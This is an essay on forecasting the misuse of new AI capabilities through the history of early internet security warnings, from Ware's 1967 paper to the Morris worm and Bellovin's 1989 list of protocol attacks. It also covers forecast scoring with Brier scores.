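# What early internet security failures teach about forecasting misuse of new AI capabilities

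## What a misuse forecast has to predict

The network engineer Bob Metcalfe warned in *The Stockings Were Hung by the Chimney with Care* (1973) that outsiders could easily break into the ARPANET, the research network that grew into the internet. In November 1988, Robert Morris released a program that copied itself across the internet and made computers unusable. American breakfast television covered the attack the next morning.

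Metcalfe's warning may have been a good prediction, as most people who read those two sentences together would conclude, but he gave no date, probability or description of the attack to come, so it is hard to say what would have proved him wrong. The same difficulty affects half a century of predictions about the misuse of computer networks. Misuse here means that a person or group deliberately uses a technology to cause harm, which excludes accidents and AI systems that act against their users. The difficulty matters again now because AI companies test their models for skills an attacker could use, such as finding flaws in software, and it takes a forecast to get from a test result to an amount of harm. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) points out that few published studies explain how much harm those skills would lead to.

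For about 25 years, the early internet had mostly academic users and presumably little worth stealing, so anyone forecasting its abuse had to imagine users who had not arrived yet. The US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency paid for the first network, the ARPANET, so that researchers in one place could use computers in another. It connected four computers at the end of 1969, according to *A Brief History of the Internet* (Leiner, Cerf and colleagues, 1997), an account by nine people who worked on the early networks; by 1981 it connected a little over 200. Universities and defence contractors could join and most other people could not, although anyone with the right phone number could dial in. In the mid-1980s the National Science Foundation, a US agency that funds research, set up a second network, the NSFNET, for all of higher education, and the Defense Department retired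 the ARPANET in 1990. The NSFNET's backbone, the long-distance trunk that connected the regional networks, was still closed to ordinary business. *Commercialization of the Internet* (Kahin, 1990) reports that from 1988 to mid-1990 traffic there had to support "scientific research and other scholarly activities". The 1992 rules, in the copy that Partan (1992) posted to a mailing list, admitted companies only through research arms doing open scholarly work. The foundation stopped paying for the backbone in April 1995, and private carriers took over.

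### The parts of a forecast

The forecast "This new tool will let attackers do great damage" combines about seven predictions, any of which can be wrong even if the others are right.

People usually argue about capability, meaning what a threat actor (anyone who might carry out an attack, from a lone hobbyist to a state agency) is able to do. When a tool increases capability, the increase is called uplift, and a forecaster has to say which task it applies to. Halstead and Righetti note that finding a vulnerability (a flaw in a system that an attacker could use) takes different skills from writing an exploit (a working method or program that takes advantage of the flaw), so a tool might help a lot with one and hardly at all with the other.

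A forecaster also has to say who will have the capability, because some kinds of threat actor are far more numerous than others. From a small survey, Halstead and Righetti estimate that the world has about a million hobbyist hackers and 10,000 to 100,000 individual professional hackers. They put the number of well-known criminal groups and organisations of similar strength at 100 to 1,000, and the number of states with serious attack programmes at perhaps 15 to 55. If these rough figures are close to right, a tool that lets a lone professional do what previously took a criminal group multiplies the number of possible attackers by about a hundred.

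A forecast must also predict willingness, the chance that a threat actor would attack if able to, given motives and deterrents. Forecasters often leave this unstated. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) describes AI in cyberattacks as pairing existing malicious intent with greater capability. That may be correct, but it is a claim about willingness and needs its own evidence about how many people want to carry out a particular attack and what has been stopping them. A new tool changes a lot if they lacked the skill, but much less if they held back because they would go to prison and earn nothing.

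Abuse for money also depends on enablers, the things besides the capability that it needs before it is worthwhile. An extortionist who can lock up a company's files still needs a way to collect payment without getting caught. Defenders also react, and they can use the same tool to find and fix the same flaws. Halstead and Righetti say that whether attackers or defenders gain more overall is contentious and hard to model.

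A forecast must also predict the size of the harm and when it will happen. The useful measure of harm is usually marginal risk, the harm a new capability adds to what would have happened without it. The forecast needs a date because without one it can never be proved wrong.

A single bad estimate can make a whole forecast badly wrong. Suppose a forecaster predicts that a new tool will let 10,000 people write a destructive worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network) within a year. The forecaster guesses that one in a hundred of them will release one, and that each worm will cost its victims $10 million.

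| | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| People able to write the worm | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share who released one | 1 in 100 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Attacks | 100 | 2 |
| Damage per attack | $10 million | $10 million |
| Total damage | $1 billion | $20 million |

The forecaster was exactly right about the capability, the number of people who had it and the damage per attack, but still overstated the harm by a factor of fifty. The same forecast would have been ten times too low if one person in ten had released a worm, because the total damage would have been $10 billion.

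Asking only whether anyone will attack hides large differences in willingness when many people have the capability. If each of *n* capable people independently attacks with probability *w*, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − (1 − *w*)^*n*. With 10,000 capable people, that chance is practically 100% if *w* is one in 100 and still about 86% if *w* is one in 5,000. A forecaster whose estimate of willingness is off by a factor of fifty could therefore give nearly the same answer as one whose estimate is right. If only five states had the capability, the answer would depend far more on willingness.

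### How to mark one

Scoring a forecast starts with resolution criteria, the written conditions that determine whether it came true, and these are harder to write than they look. Before surveying experts about worms, Halstead and Righetti ran two rounds of trial questions, revising the wording each time based on how people had interpreted it. They asked experts for the probability of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion in damage. Their own estimate for NotPetya, a 2017 worm and plausibly the costliest cyberattack so far, is about $10 billion, and they judge many published figures for past worms unreliable. If someone had asked that question about 2017, the answer could have depended on whose estimate the criteria named.

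The marker also needs something to compare the forecast with, usually the base rate, which is how often that kind of event has happened in the past. A forecaster who cannot beat the base rate has added nothing to it. The base rate for attacks by lone hackers depends heavily on the years counted, because individuals regularly released large worms between 1998 and 2005, but the major attacks since then have mostly come from states. If a kind of attack has never happened, its base rate is zero even though it could still happen.

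For forecasts that come with probabilities, the standard mark is the Brier score. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it at the US Weather Bureau, where the worry was that forecasters would play to the scoring system when they should have been reporting what they believed. In the form now common for yes-or-no questions, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, set out, it is the squared gap between the forecast *f* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose two people forecast an attack, and no attack comes:

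- Forecast of 90%: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81
- Forecast of 20%: (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04

Lower Brier scores are better, with 0 being perfect and 1 the worst possible. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Scores are averaged over many questions. Brier's original version also counted the error on the "no" side, which doubles every score, so older figures need to be halved. In Brier's worked example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, while forecasting the base rate of 30% every time would have scored 0.42. On today's scale, those scores are 0.095 and 0.21. In early 2026, superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) had a score of 0.086 on ForecastBench, a test that adjusts for question difficulty, and the best AI models had 0.103 (Kučinskas et al.).

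Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome makes honesty the best strategy. If the true probability of an event is *p*, a forecaster who answers *f* can expect a score of (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The answer doesn't affect the second term, and the first is smallest when *f* equals *p*. If the gap were not squared, someone who thought an attack 20% likely would do best to answer 0%.

The Brier score works well for events that happen fairly often, but it barely distinguishes good forecasts from bad ones for the rare, very large attacks that people worry about most. If a disaster has a true probability of 1%, a forecaster who says 1% expects a score of 0.0099, and one who says "never" expects 0.0100. It would take well over a thousand such questions to tell the two apart reliably, and the forecaster who says "never" scores slightly better on each question where the disaster doesn't happen.

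Expected harm has a similar problem. Halstead and Righetti give the example of an attack that is 20% likely in a year and would cost $10 billion, for an expected loss of $2 billion. That figure is sensible for deciding how much to spend on defence, but the actual loss that year will be either zero or $10 billion, and neither result alone would show whether 20% was a good estimate.

### Why old predictions are hard to mark

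Few of the early predictions about networks included probabilities, so scoring them takes judgement, and the person judging already knows what happened. People who know an outcome tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which is called hindsight bias. Someone who has heard of the 1988 worm will read Metcalfe's memo as a forecast of it. A partial remedy is to ask which other histories the same words would have fitted. Metcalfe's memo would have fitted a decade of stolen passwords without a worm equally well.

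The predictions that survive are also a biased sample, because people tend to repeat striking ones, especially those that turned out to be brilliant or ridiculous. Larry Roberts, who led the design of the ARPANET, wrote in 1967 that messaging was "not an important motivation for a network of scientific computers", and people still quote him because email soon became the network's main use. Cautious, middling forecasts from the same years have mostly been lost. *Computer networks and the Internet* (Clark, Field and Richards, 2010) takes its quotations from the early 1990s from an online archive of internet predictions, and reports that the archive held nothing from before 1990. Counting hits and misses in a collection like that gives a poor estimate of how good forecasters were.

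Failures to mention misuse are even harder to count, because they leave no statement to score. Clark and colleagues describe the early visions of networking as positive and rather narrow, aimed mainly at helping scientists and scholars work. They find little caution in an influential National Research Council report on a national research network, published in 1988, the same year as the worm. (Clark sat on the committee.) Leaving out abuse was arguably a bigger forecasting failure than any wrong prediction.

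The predictions that do survive are often too vague to check. The internet activist John Perry Barlow wrote in 1994 that future business would take place "in a world made more of verbs than nouns", which no event could prove or disprove. Alvin Toffler, a writer on the future, came closer in 1993 when he asked readers to think of "the very, very smart hacker sitting in Tehran" who might neutralise a great deal of military power. He specified a kind of attacker and a place, but not how much power or by when. A checkable version would have been much duller and less likely to end up in an archive. It might have read: before 2003, a government will publicly blame a person in Iran for a computer intrusion that stops a military operation for at least a day, probability 10%.

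A forecast can be self-defeating, meaning that it prevents the thing it predicts. If an engineer warns that a flaw will lead to an attack and administrators fix it, the attack never happens and the prediction looks wrong, even though the engineer was right to issue it. An attack can similarly change the chance of later attacks. Halstead and Righetti note that a first major worm might prompt better security or inspire copycats. They could not model either effect well, so they limited their estimates to the first attack. They cite some evidence that big worms in the past did lead to better security in the medium term.

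A forecaster can allow for the possibility that a warning prevents the attack by giving two probabilities, one if defenders act and one if they don't. Almost nobody did this in the 1970s or 1980s, so anyone scoring a warning from that period has to find out what people fixed, whether they fixed it after the warning, and whether they fixed it because of the warning. Without that evidence, any forecaster whose attack never came could claim that the warning had worked.

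## Warnings on the research network, 1967 to 1987

The first serious warnings came before the network existed. In April 1967 Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military, chaired a conference session on how shared computers might leak information. Until then most computers had run one job after another in a single room, and a guard on the door was a reasonable defence. The newer time-sharing machines served many people at once, some at distant terminals, and a guard could not stop a user who connected over a telephone line.

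*Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (Ware, 1967) named several kinds of attacker. Foreign agents would target military machines. Companies might spy on competitors, which could be profitable and carry less legal risk than other kinds of espionage. Others might want a computer's files on private individuals. Staff were also a danger. An operator could replace the program that guarded the system with a rigged one, and a programmer and an engineer working together could bug a machine so well that nobody noticed for a long time. The last kind was the "ingenious user", who had a legitimate account and learned enough about the system's software to change it undetected.

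Ware based the forecast on incentives, without claiming that any of this was happening. The session would assume that the problem existed "at least in principle if not in fact". An outsider would spend money to get a piece of information, and its owner would spend money to protect it, according to what it was worth to each of them. The best prediction in the paper may be the one about defenders. Ware expected owners of civilian data to pay for protection only against the threats they could see, and to settle for much less than a sophisticated attack called for.

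Two of Ware's other predictions also look good. He thought that computer networks would inevitably become international, and that a foreign government might one day use its professional spies against a private company's network. He also saw that military habits would not carry over to commercial networks. A soldier who received a secret by mistake was under orders to report it, but a commercial network might join people from many companies who had no common authority and perhaps no shared code of ethics, so its designers could not rely on their good will.

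By October 1967 ARPA, which would soon build the ARPANET, had set up a task force on computer security. Ware chaired it, and its members included Larry Roberts, the network's lead designer. Its report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, was published by the Defense Science Board in 1970, when the ARPANET was a few months old. The task force concluded that existing technology could protect a closed system, in which every user had a security clearance and every terminal and line was physically protected, but not an open system, in which uncleared users worked at unprotected terminals over unprotected lines.

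The ARPANET was an open system by that definition. The task force advised keeping classified information off open systems, but it did not tell anyone to stop building them. Because the ARPANET was for unclassified research, its builders could fairly think they had complied.

The task force described attacks in more detail than Ware had in 1967. If access codes had four digits, a user could try numbers until one opened a file. A programmer could leave a "trap door", a hidden way past the controls. Someone with an illegal terminal on the line could intercept a user's sign-off message and carry on in that user's place. The task force also considered what is now called denial of service, in which attackers want only to make a system unusable. It wanted some form of rationing so that no intruder could seize more than a fixed share of the machine.

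It did not put probabilities on any of this, on the grounds that nobody could list all the ways that hardware and software might fail, so nobody could work out the chance of a leak. Paper files could not provide what a modern forecaster would call a base rate, because nobody knew how often those leaked either.

Few people outside defence work could have read the report at the time. Everything in it could be found in a good technical library, but the government classified it because officials from the intelligence agencies had taken part and readers might mistake it for official policy. It stayed classified for nine years, as Ware (2000) recalled when RAND put the text online.

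### Attackers who already had an account

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different clearances, or none, to share the same computers, and it asked a panel what that would take. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the panel's findings. James P. Anderson, a consultant, had also served on Ware's task force. The study concentrated on one of the attackers Ware had described, the user with a legitimate account, whom Anderson called the malicious user.

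The usual defence was to put a barrier around the computer and everyone who used it. If everyone inside had the highest clearance, the threat from inside disappeared "by definition", in Anderson's words, though a cleared user could still attack the system. Once people without clearances could write and run programs on the machine, the barrier was no use, because an attacker among them was already inside it.

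Anderson blamed the designers' assumptions. The designers had "never considered other than a benign environment", in which any apparent violation was an accident, and they had dismissed deliberate attack as unrealistic for commercial customers. Their controls therefore contained mistakes well but were bad at stopping attackers.

"Tiger teams", groups of testers who tried to break into systems, had attacked both ordinary commercial systems and ones with added security, and Anderson knew of no team that had failed. He didn't think much of the method, since a team's failure would have shown only that this team had failed. The teams' successes left little doubt that a skilled programmer with an account could take over the machine, but they couldn't show how many programmers with accounts would want to.

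The proposed remedy was a "reference monitor", a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. It had to meet three conditions:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- No program can bypass it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson applied these conditions to GCOS III, the operating system of a large Honeywell computer. GCOS III did most of its work with the memory checks switched off, and it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test exhaustively. Anderson thought that designers had to start with security, because there was little chance of making such a system secure afterwards.

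The study has only a paragraph or so on networks, but it's the closest anyone came in this period to foreseeing the attack of 1988. Computers on a network accepted one another's messages on the "questionable basis" that the machine at the other end was secure. If a malicious user gained control of one computer, Anderson wrote, the whole network might be compromised. The panel knew too little about the problem to say more, and recommended exploratory research. (In 1985 Robert Morris, who later wrote the 1988 worm, described a way to forge a connection so that it seemed to come from a trusted machine.)

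### Bad passwords and junk mail

When Metcalfe wrote his Christmas memo in December 1973, he had a list of recent break-ins, which Ware and Anderson had lacked. The memo, described at the start of this history's first section, is number 602 in the Requests for Comments, or RFCs, the series of memos in which the network's engineers proposed and argued about designs. It is less than a page long and gives three reasons why the ARPANET was open to attack.

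The first problem was weak passwords. Sites had always relied on their machines being physically hard to reach, and had not adjusted to users who could connect from anywhere. Many people still used their first names, their initials, the name of the computer spelled backwards, or a row of adjacent keys such as ZXCVBNM. Ware had already warned in 1967 that anyone could learn a permanent password by stealth, but the passwords Metcalfe described were so easy to guess that attackers had little need for stealth.

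The second was the TIP, a machine that let people dial into the ARPANET from a terminal without going through a computer of their own. Callers did not have to identify themselves, and the TIP's phone numbers were being passed around freely. Metcalfe expected some callers to be people who had previously cheated the telephone company for fun.

The third was a "lingering affection" for the challenge of breaking into systems, which persisted even though everybody knew that breaking in was easy and crashing a machine was easier still. This part of the memo matters most to a forecaster because it concerns people's willingness to attack. Ware described attackers who wanted information and would weigh its value against what it would take to get it, whereas Metcalfe described people who broke in for fun, so even a computer with nothing worth stealing was a target.

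As evidence, Metcalfe reported that in recent weeks people who knew what they were risking had crashed at least two major computers on the network, in suspicious circumstances. On a third machine, two Los Angeles high-school students had obtained the "wheel" password, which gave its holder full control. Metcalfe suspected that the number of dangerous violations was larger than anyone knew and was growing.

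Three incidents are too few to extrapolate much from, so the memo is better as a report than as a forecast. But its great advantage over Anderson's study was that its fixes were easier to make. Metcalfe's first two complaints called for better passwords and a login prompt, while Anderson wanted the Air Force to redesign the operating system. Fifteen years later, weak passwords were still one of the ways the Morris worm got into computers, according to SC Magazine (2019), a trade publication on computer security.

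Two years after Metcalfe, Jon Postel, a computer scientist who edited the RFC series, pointed out in *On the Junk Mail Problem* (1975) that a computer on the ARPANET had no way to refuse messages. It had to read everything that arrived before it could throw any of it away, so one sender could tie up both the computer and the network. Postel called this a "denial of service" to the normal users.

Postel proposed letting a host, meaning any computer attached to the network, tell the network to "refuse messages from Host X". He saw two ways this could be done by the IMPs (Interface Message Processors), the small machines that carried traffic between hosts. The receiving host's IMP could keep a list of unwelcome senders and discard their messages on arrival, but the messages would still have crossed the network. Or it could pass the refusal to the sender's IMP, which would stop the messages at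 the source. A host could count unwanted messages from each sender and refuse that sender once the rate passed a threshold.

Despite its title, Postel's memo is mainly about messages from a "malfunctioning Host", a broken machine. It also mentions senders that are misbehaving or "simply annoying", which is the closest it comes to describing a person with a motive, but it doesn't mention advertisers or anyone else who would profit from sending the messages. CircleID (2008), a website about internet infrastructure, credited Postel with predicting local blacklists and rate limiting, and both did become standard defences. Postel was right about the mechanism and the defence, but someone planning for the later growth of spam would also have needed to know who would send it and why.

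The proposed defence also depended on the network having few hosts, with stable identities. Refusing a host works well if it is one faulty computer at a university, but much less well if it has hundreds of innocent users or if the sender can return the next day as a different host.

### What the builders remember

Much of what people now say about the early network comes from interviews its builders gave forty or more years later. The interviews help explain why people made the choices they did, but the builders already knew how things had turned out, and the documents contradict them in places.

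In the best-known account, David Clark, the internet's chief protocol architect in the 1980s, told the Washington Post in 2015 that the designers had known about untrustworthy people and had thought they could exclude them. The historian Janet Abbate told the same newspaper that the designers thought they were building a classroom and it turned into a bank. A bank, unlike a classroom, serves strangers and holds a lot of money, so her comparison contains two separate forecasting errors, one about who would be on the network and one about what would be worth taking.

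Other builders describe how the exclusion was supposed to work. Steve Crocker, who started the RFC series, told SC Magazine that it wasn't hard to track down an abuser because so few people were on the project. David Walden, who helped build the IMPs, says in Xconomy's *What ARPANET's History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity* that if somebody at one of the sites had misbehaved, somebody would have been fired. Peter Denning, who later helped set up a sister network for universities, remembers the ARPANET as closed, telling Xconomy that "you couldn't get in."

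Metcalfe's memo shows that the assumption that bad users could be kept out had already failed in a small way by Christmas 1973. The ARPANET had only 37 nodes that year, but people could already dial in without giving a name. Two of those who got into a machine were schoolchildren, whom no employer could discipline. The builders probably remember that membership of the network was restricted, but this didn't stop outsiders from getting access.

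Denning also recalls a seminar on operating systems at the University of Colorado in January 1972, where the participants discussed whether messages should carry proof of who had sent them. Denning wanted this because the network showed which computer a login request came from but not which person. Most participants voted against "caller ID", as Denning now calls it, because they believed users had a right to be anonymous. Denning thinks that many of today's attacks would fail if they had voted for it.

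That seems too strong. The evidence is one person's memory of a meeting 47 years earlier, and a seminar could not have bound the engineers who settled the internet's protocols a decade later. Sender identification would have helped with Metcalfe's anonymous callers, but much less with the stolen password in Los Angeles, since a system that identifies people by their passwords would identify the thief as the password's owner. The recollection is better evidence for the narrower point that some of the people involved knew about the anonymity problem nearly two years before Metcalfe complained of it.

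Clark and Vint Cerf, one of the two designers of the internet's core protocols, offer reasons for leaving security out. "It wasn't that we ignored security, we thought about it a lot," Clark told SC Magazine. Encryption equipment came in separate, expensive boxes, and public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a key, did not exist yet. This explanation is good for the early 1970s but weaker for January 1983, when the ARPANET switched to the new protocols, because Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had published the idea of public-key encryption in 1976. Cerf gives a stronger reason, which is that encryption might have made the network so difficult to use that few people would have adopted it. Crocker likewise says that they traded security for speed, and that the rapid growth of the 1990s would otherwise have been slower.

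Clark also criticizes the security advice available to the internet's designers, and the documents support his criticism. Almost the only people the designers could ask were from the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service. Spies worry about a third party listening in on two parties who trust each other. Most internet traffic was between parties who were willing to communicate but did not know whether to trust each other. Ware's 1967 paper has the same slant. It is almost entirely about information leaking out, and forged email and floods of junk mail don't leak information. People could already forge email in the late 1970s. Dan Lynch, who ran the computing facilities at the research institute SRI International, recalls showing a colonel how easy it was, after the colonel had become keen on email for military use.

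### "Security issues are not discussed in this memo"

For years, many RFCs dismissed security in one sentence. In May 2026 Brian Carpenter, a network engineer who worked at CERN, the European physics laboratory, asked on an internet history mailing list when people had begun to think seriously about security. In *Security issues are not discussed in this memo*, Carpenter (2026) traced the "infamous phrase" of the title to an RFC of March 1992 and said that engineers used it liberally for a long time afterwards.

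The RFC *Introduction to the STD Notes* (Postel, 1992) required every internet standard to contain a section on security, but its own "Security Considerations" section stated that security issues were not discussed. The memo was about how to number documents, so there was little to discuss. The same statement did more harm in memos that described working protocols.

Carpenter recalls that security sections became normal only around 1989 and that most were very weak for many years. The IAB, the board that oversees the internet's architecture, similarly described them in a later draft as historically "relatively weak". Crocker (2026), replying to Carpenter, confirms the date and remembers becoming the first director for security in the internet's standards body in about October 1989 and suggesting a compulsory security section then.

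That was a year after the Morris worm, which Skinner (2026), another contributor to the discussion, credits with making network engineers more conscious of security. Work on security could have started sooner. According to Day (2026), the engineers working on OSI, a rival set of network standards, started in about 1982 by planning which security standards they would need. OSI lost to the internet's protocols for many reasons, so its failure is weak evidence about whether the planning was worthwhile.

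### Marking the period

The attackers whom people expected can be compared with those who had turned up by the end of 1987.

| Expected attacker | Who expected it | What had happened by the end of 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign spies | Ware, 1967 | West German hackers broke into US military computers and sold material to the KGB |
| Companies spying on rivals | Ware, 1967 | Hard to mark, since victims had good reason to keep quiet |
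| Users with accounts who take over the machine | Anderson, 1972 | Testers did it every time; how often real users did is unknown |
| People who break in for the challenge | Metcalfe, 1973 | They had come before the warning |
| Faulty computers that flood others with messages | Postel, 1975 | A real risk, but deliberate senders became the larger problem |

The spying case is the most informative because it bears on several warnings. In August 1986 Clifford Stoll, who helped to run the computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, noticed an intruder and decided to watch. Stoll's 1988 article *Stalking the Wily Hacker* describes how the intruder tried about 450 computers and got into more than 30, often by guessing common account names and passwords. Tracing the calls to West Germany took nearly a year, which shows that abusers were no longer easy to track down. A German court later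 convicted the intruder and two associates of spying for the KGB.

Ware was therefore right about the foreign government, but the intruders more closely resembled the ones Metcalfe had described. They were hobbyists who found a buyer. Anyone who had prepared separately for professional spies and bored teenagers would have had trouble classifying them. At CERN, Carpenter's colleagues began to see what Carpenter calls elementary attacks in about 1986, mostly over a network that used the computer maker Digital's own protocols.

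Metcalfe's warning about passwords and Anderson's about designing security in from the start were right but went largely unheeded. Anderson complained in 1972 that even Ware's report had not had the intended impact. A US National Bureau of Standards report by Abbott, Chin and colleagues (1976) still described a tendency for the same security flaw to reappear in one system after another, although the bureau had sent drafts and lists of flaws to the manufacturers. None of these warnings can be credited with preventing what it predicted, because the flaws were still there.

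Ignoring the warnings was not obviously foolish at the time. The known damage up to about 1985 was small, the fixes Anderson wanted were expensive, and a network that was harder to use might have had far fewer users. Ignoring the warnings about weak passwords was harder to justify, since better ones would have cost almost nothing. Nobody fixed them, probably in part because it was nobody's job. CERN, for example, appointed its first network security person in about 1988.

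No one in these twenty years said when the attacks they warned of would happen, which makes Anderson's warning about networks hard to judge. Stoll's intruder had used the Berkeley computer to reach others, a small version of what Anderson described. But no attacker had yet used one captured computer to bring down much of the internet. Anyone judging the warning in December 1987, fifteen years after the study, would have called it a false alarm, and would have had to reverse that judgment eleven months later, after the Morris worm.

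## The Morris worm and the predictions Bellovin later marked, 1988 to 2000

Robert Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released the worm on the evening of 2 November 1988. He released it from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to disguise where it came from, according to the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991). By the next morning it had reached most of the big US research centres.

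The worm infected only two makes of computer, both running versions of the Unix operating system from the University of California, Berkeley. It had four ways in, which Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, describes in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (2003):

- **Email.** Many sites had left a testing feature switched on in sendmail, the program that handled their mail. It let a stranger address a message to a set of commands, which the computer then ran.
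- **A directory program.** The finger program, which looked up information about users, set aside 512 bytes for each request and never checked the length. The worm sent 536 bytes, and the excess overwrote the part of memory that determined what the computer did next.
- **Passwords.** The worm tried users' own names, then a list of 432 words, then the computer's dictionary.
- **Trust.** Many computers let in users from certain other machines without a password, so the worm could move from one to the next.

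Anderson had worried about trust between machines in 1972, and Metcalfe had complained about passwords in 1973. Several people had also reported the sendmail feature to Berkeley, but the next release still had it switched on, according to *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), an account by two of the MIT programmers who analyzed the worm.

Morris's own forecast was badly wrong. He wanted the worm to spread widely without anyone noticing, so each new copy was supposed to check whether the computer already had one. Administrators could have beaten this check by making their computers falsely answer yes, so Morris had the worm disregard the answer about one time in seven. He expected few extra copies and thought routine restarts every week or two would clear them.

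Morris had underestimated how often infected computers would attack one another. A machine at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attempts in one night. If that many had succeeded, and one in seven copies had kept running even though the machine was already infected, about 32 copies would have been running by morning. A test on a few computers might not have revealed the mistake, because the number of attacks on each machine grew with the number of machines infected.

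Programming errors made the damage worse. Eichin and Rochlis found that the worm's check for other copies often failed when several copies started within seconds of each other, or when the computer was already slow. The worm destroyed no files, but it used so much computing power that some machines crashed. When Morris realised what was happening, he contacted a friend at Harvard, who anonymously posted instructions at 3:34 a.m. for stopping the worm. The instructions took more than a day to get through, partly because sites had shut down their email to keep the worm out.

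### How much damage the worm did

The usual estimate that the worm infected 6,000 computers, or a tenth of the internet, comes from a television interview. On 3 November, MIT staff told a Boston station that the internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected about 10% of the 2,000 at MIT. That percentage was "a pure guess", according to Eichin and Rochlis, but reporters applied it to the whole internet. Nobody made an official count, partly because no one was responsible for making one, according to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. A Harvard researcher who asked users over the internet estimated that 1,000 to 3,000 computers were infected.

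Estimates of the cost differ even more. The Harvard researcher estimated $100,000 to $10 million. John McAfee of the Computer Virus Industry Association claimed $96 million, which a Cornell inquiry called "grossly exaggerated and self-serving". Virus Bulletin's *Morris Sentenced* reports that most knowledgeable observers accepted Spafford's figure of $200,000. That looks too low, because GAO found that two government laboratories alone put their losses at $100,000 and $72,500.

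Morris's aim is also uncertain. The Second Circuit accepted that he wanted to demonstrate how poor network security was. Spafford is more cautious, noting that the worm contained no code to damage anything, though Morris could easily have added some, but also had no way to stop. He also thought an accidental release unlikely because the worm was so complicated to start. Morris had still not explained himself in public 15 years later.

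The worm is an awkward case of misuse because Morris broke into the computers deliberately but probably didn't intend the damage. The court did not have to settle whether he did, because it ruled that prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to get into the computers. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. A forecaster in 1987 listing the people with a reason to crash the internet would probably have left out a student who wanted his program to go unnoticed.

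The main institution to come out of the attack was CERT, the Computer Emergency Response Team, which was founded only after a second incident. About 50 people met officials on 8 November and concluded that the worm's defeat was almost entirely due to programmers who happened to know each other. They recommended a permanent crisis centre, but nobody had set one up by 29 November, when an intruder broke into a computer on Milnet, the military's part of the internet. The Defense Department's research agency then founded CERT at Carnegie Mellon University, at first to cover only Milnet and the ARPANET.

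### Spafford's predictions and his verdict

Spafford ended a 1989 paper on the worm with predictions. He thought people would most likely be more conscious of security "for at least a short while". There might be new laws, and software companies might test their products differently. He also thought it possible that nothing significant would change.

This was sensible but nearly impossible to get wrong. The most checkable prediction, about laws, came true, as many governments passed laws against computer misuse. But by 2003, courts had convicted fewer than a dozen people of crimes involving malicious software.

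Fifteen years after the worm, Spafford concluded that computer scientists had failed to learn from it. The worm had exploited misplaced trust, unchecked input and unsafe default settings, and all three were still common. More than a quarter of newly reported flaws were of the same type as the one in finger. New viruses had appeared about once a month in 1988, and companies were now hearing of more than ten a day. He questioned CERT's usefulness because it published warnings weeks or months after the mailing lists did, if at all.

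The verdict is a little harsh. The internet had grown enormously, so a count of new viruses doesn't show how much riskier each computer had become. Spafford also notes that every modern version of Unix by then hid the file of encrypted passwords that the worm had read. Programmers had fixed that weakness but kept writing software with the same kinds of flaw.

### Bellovin's list of attacks

In April 1989, Steven Bellovin, a researcher at Bell Laboratories, published a set of predictions that is much easier to mark. He had helped build the laboratory's internal network and had seen badly configured machines disrupt other people's traffic. He reasoned that if something could happen by accident, someone could do it on purpose. He went through the internet's main protocols, the rules computers use to exchange messages, and described how an attacker could abuse each one. *A Look Back at "Security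 Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite"* (2004) reprints the 1989 paper with his comments on what had happened since.

Bellovin left out programming errors like the ones the worm used, reasoning that old bugs get fixed and new ones appear. A flaw in a protocol is much harder to remove because new software has to keep working with the old.

The attack he described in most detail was the forged connection, which Morris had written about in 1985. Some computers let trusted machines run commands without a password, and recognised those machines only by the address on their messages. An attacker could put a false address on a message, but a connection began with a simple test:

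1. The caller sends a request to connect.
2. The server sends a number to the caller's address.
3. The caller sends that number back.

An attacker who used a trusted machine's address would not see the number, because the server would send it to the trusted machine. But Berkeley's software made the numbers predictable by adding a fixed amount every second and half that amount for each new connection. The attacker could connect openly once, look at the number and work out the next one. The real trusted machine might reject a connection it hadn't started, so the attacker had to flood it with requests or wait until it was switched off.

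The official specification required a counter that advanced about 250,000 times a second, but Bellovin showed that an attacker could still guess its value. An attacker who could predict a message's travel time to within 10 milliseconds would have only 2,500 possible numbers to try (0.01 × 250,000). At five seconds a guess, Bellovin expected a reasonable chance of success after 7,500 seconds and near-certainty within a day. If the guesses are independent, the chance is about 45% after 7,500 seconds (1 − (1 − 1/2,500)^1,500) and 99.9% after a day.

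The idea got little attention until the hacker Kevin Mitnick used it against Tsutomu Shimomura, a security researcher, at the end of 1994. Bellovin published a fuller fix in 1996.

The table lists the attacks in the 1989 paper and what Bellovin later reported about each.

| Attack described in April 1989 | When it appeared | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Forged email | Before 1989 | None |
| Guessing passwords with help from public directories | Password guessing was already common | None |
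| False error messages that cut off connections | Early and mid-1990s | Roughly 1 to 6 years |
| Forged connections | End of 1994 | Over 5 years (nearly 10 from Morris's paper) |
| Taking over another user's open connection | Demonstrated in 1995 | About 6 years |
| Flooding a machine with connection requests | 1996 | About 7 years |
| Broadcasts that swamp a network | By 1998, in a more dangerous form | About 9 years |
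| False routing information | Used by spammers by 2004 | Up to 15 years |
| False answers from the domain name system, which turns names into addresses | By 2004 | Up to 15 years |
| Impersonating a machine on a local network | By 2004 | Up to 15 years |
| Dictating the route that replies take | No date given | Unknown |
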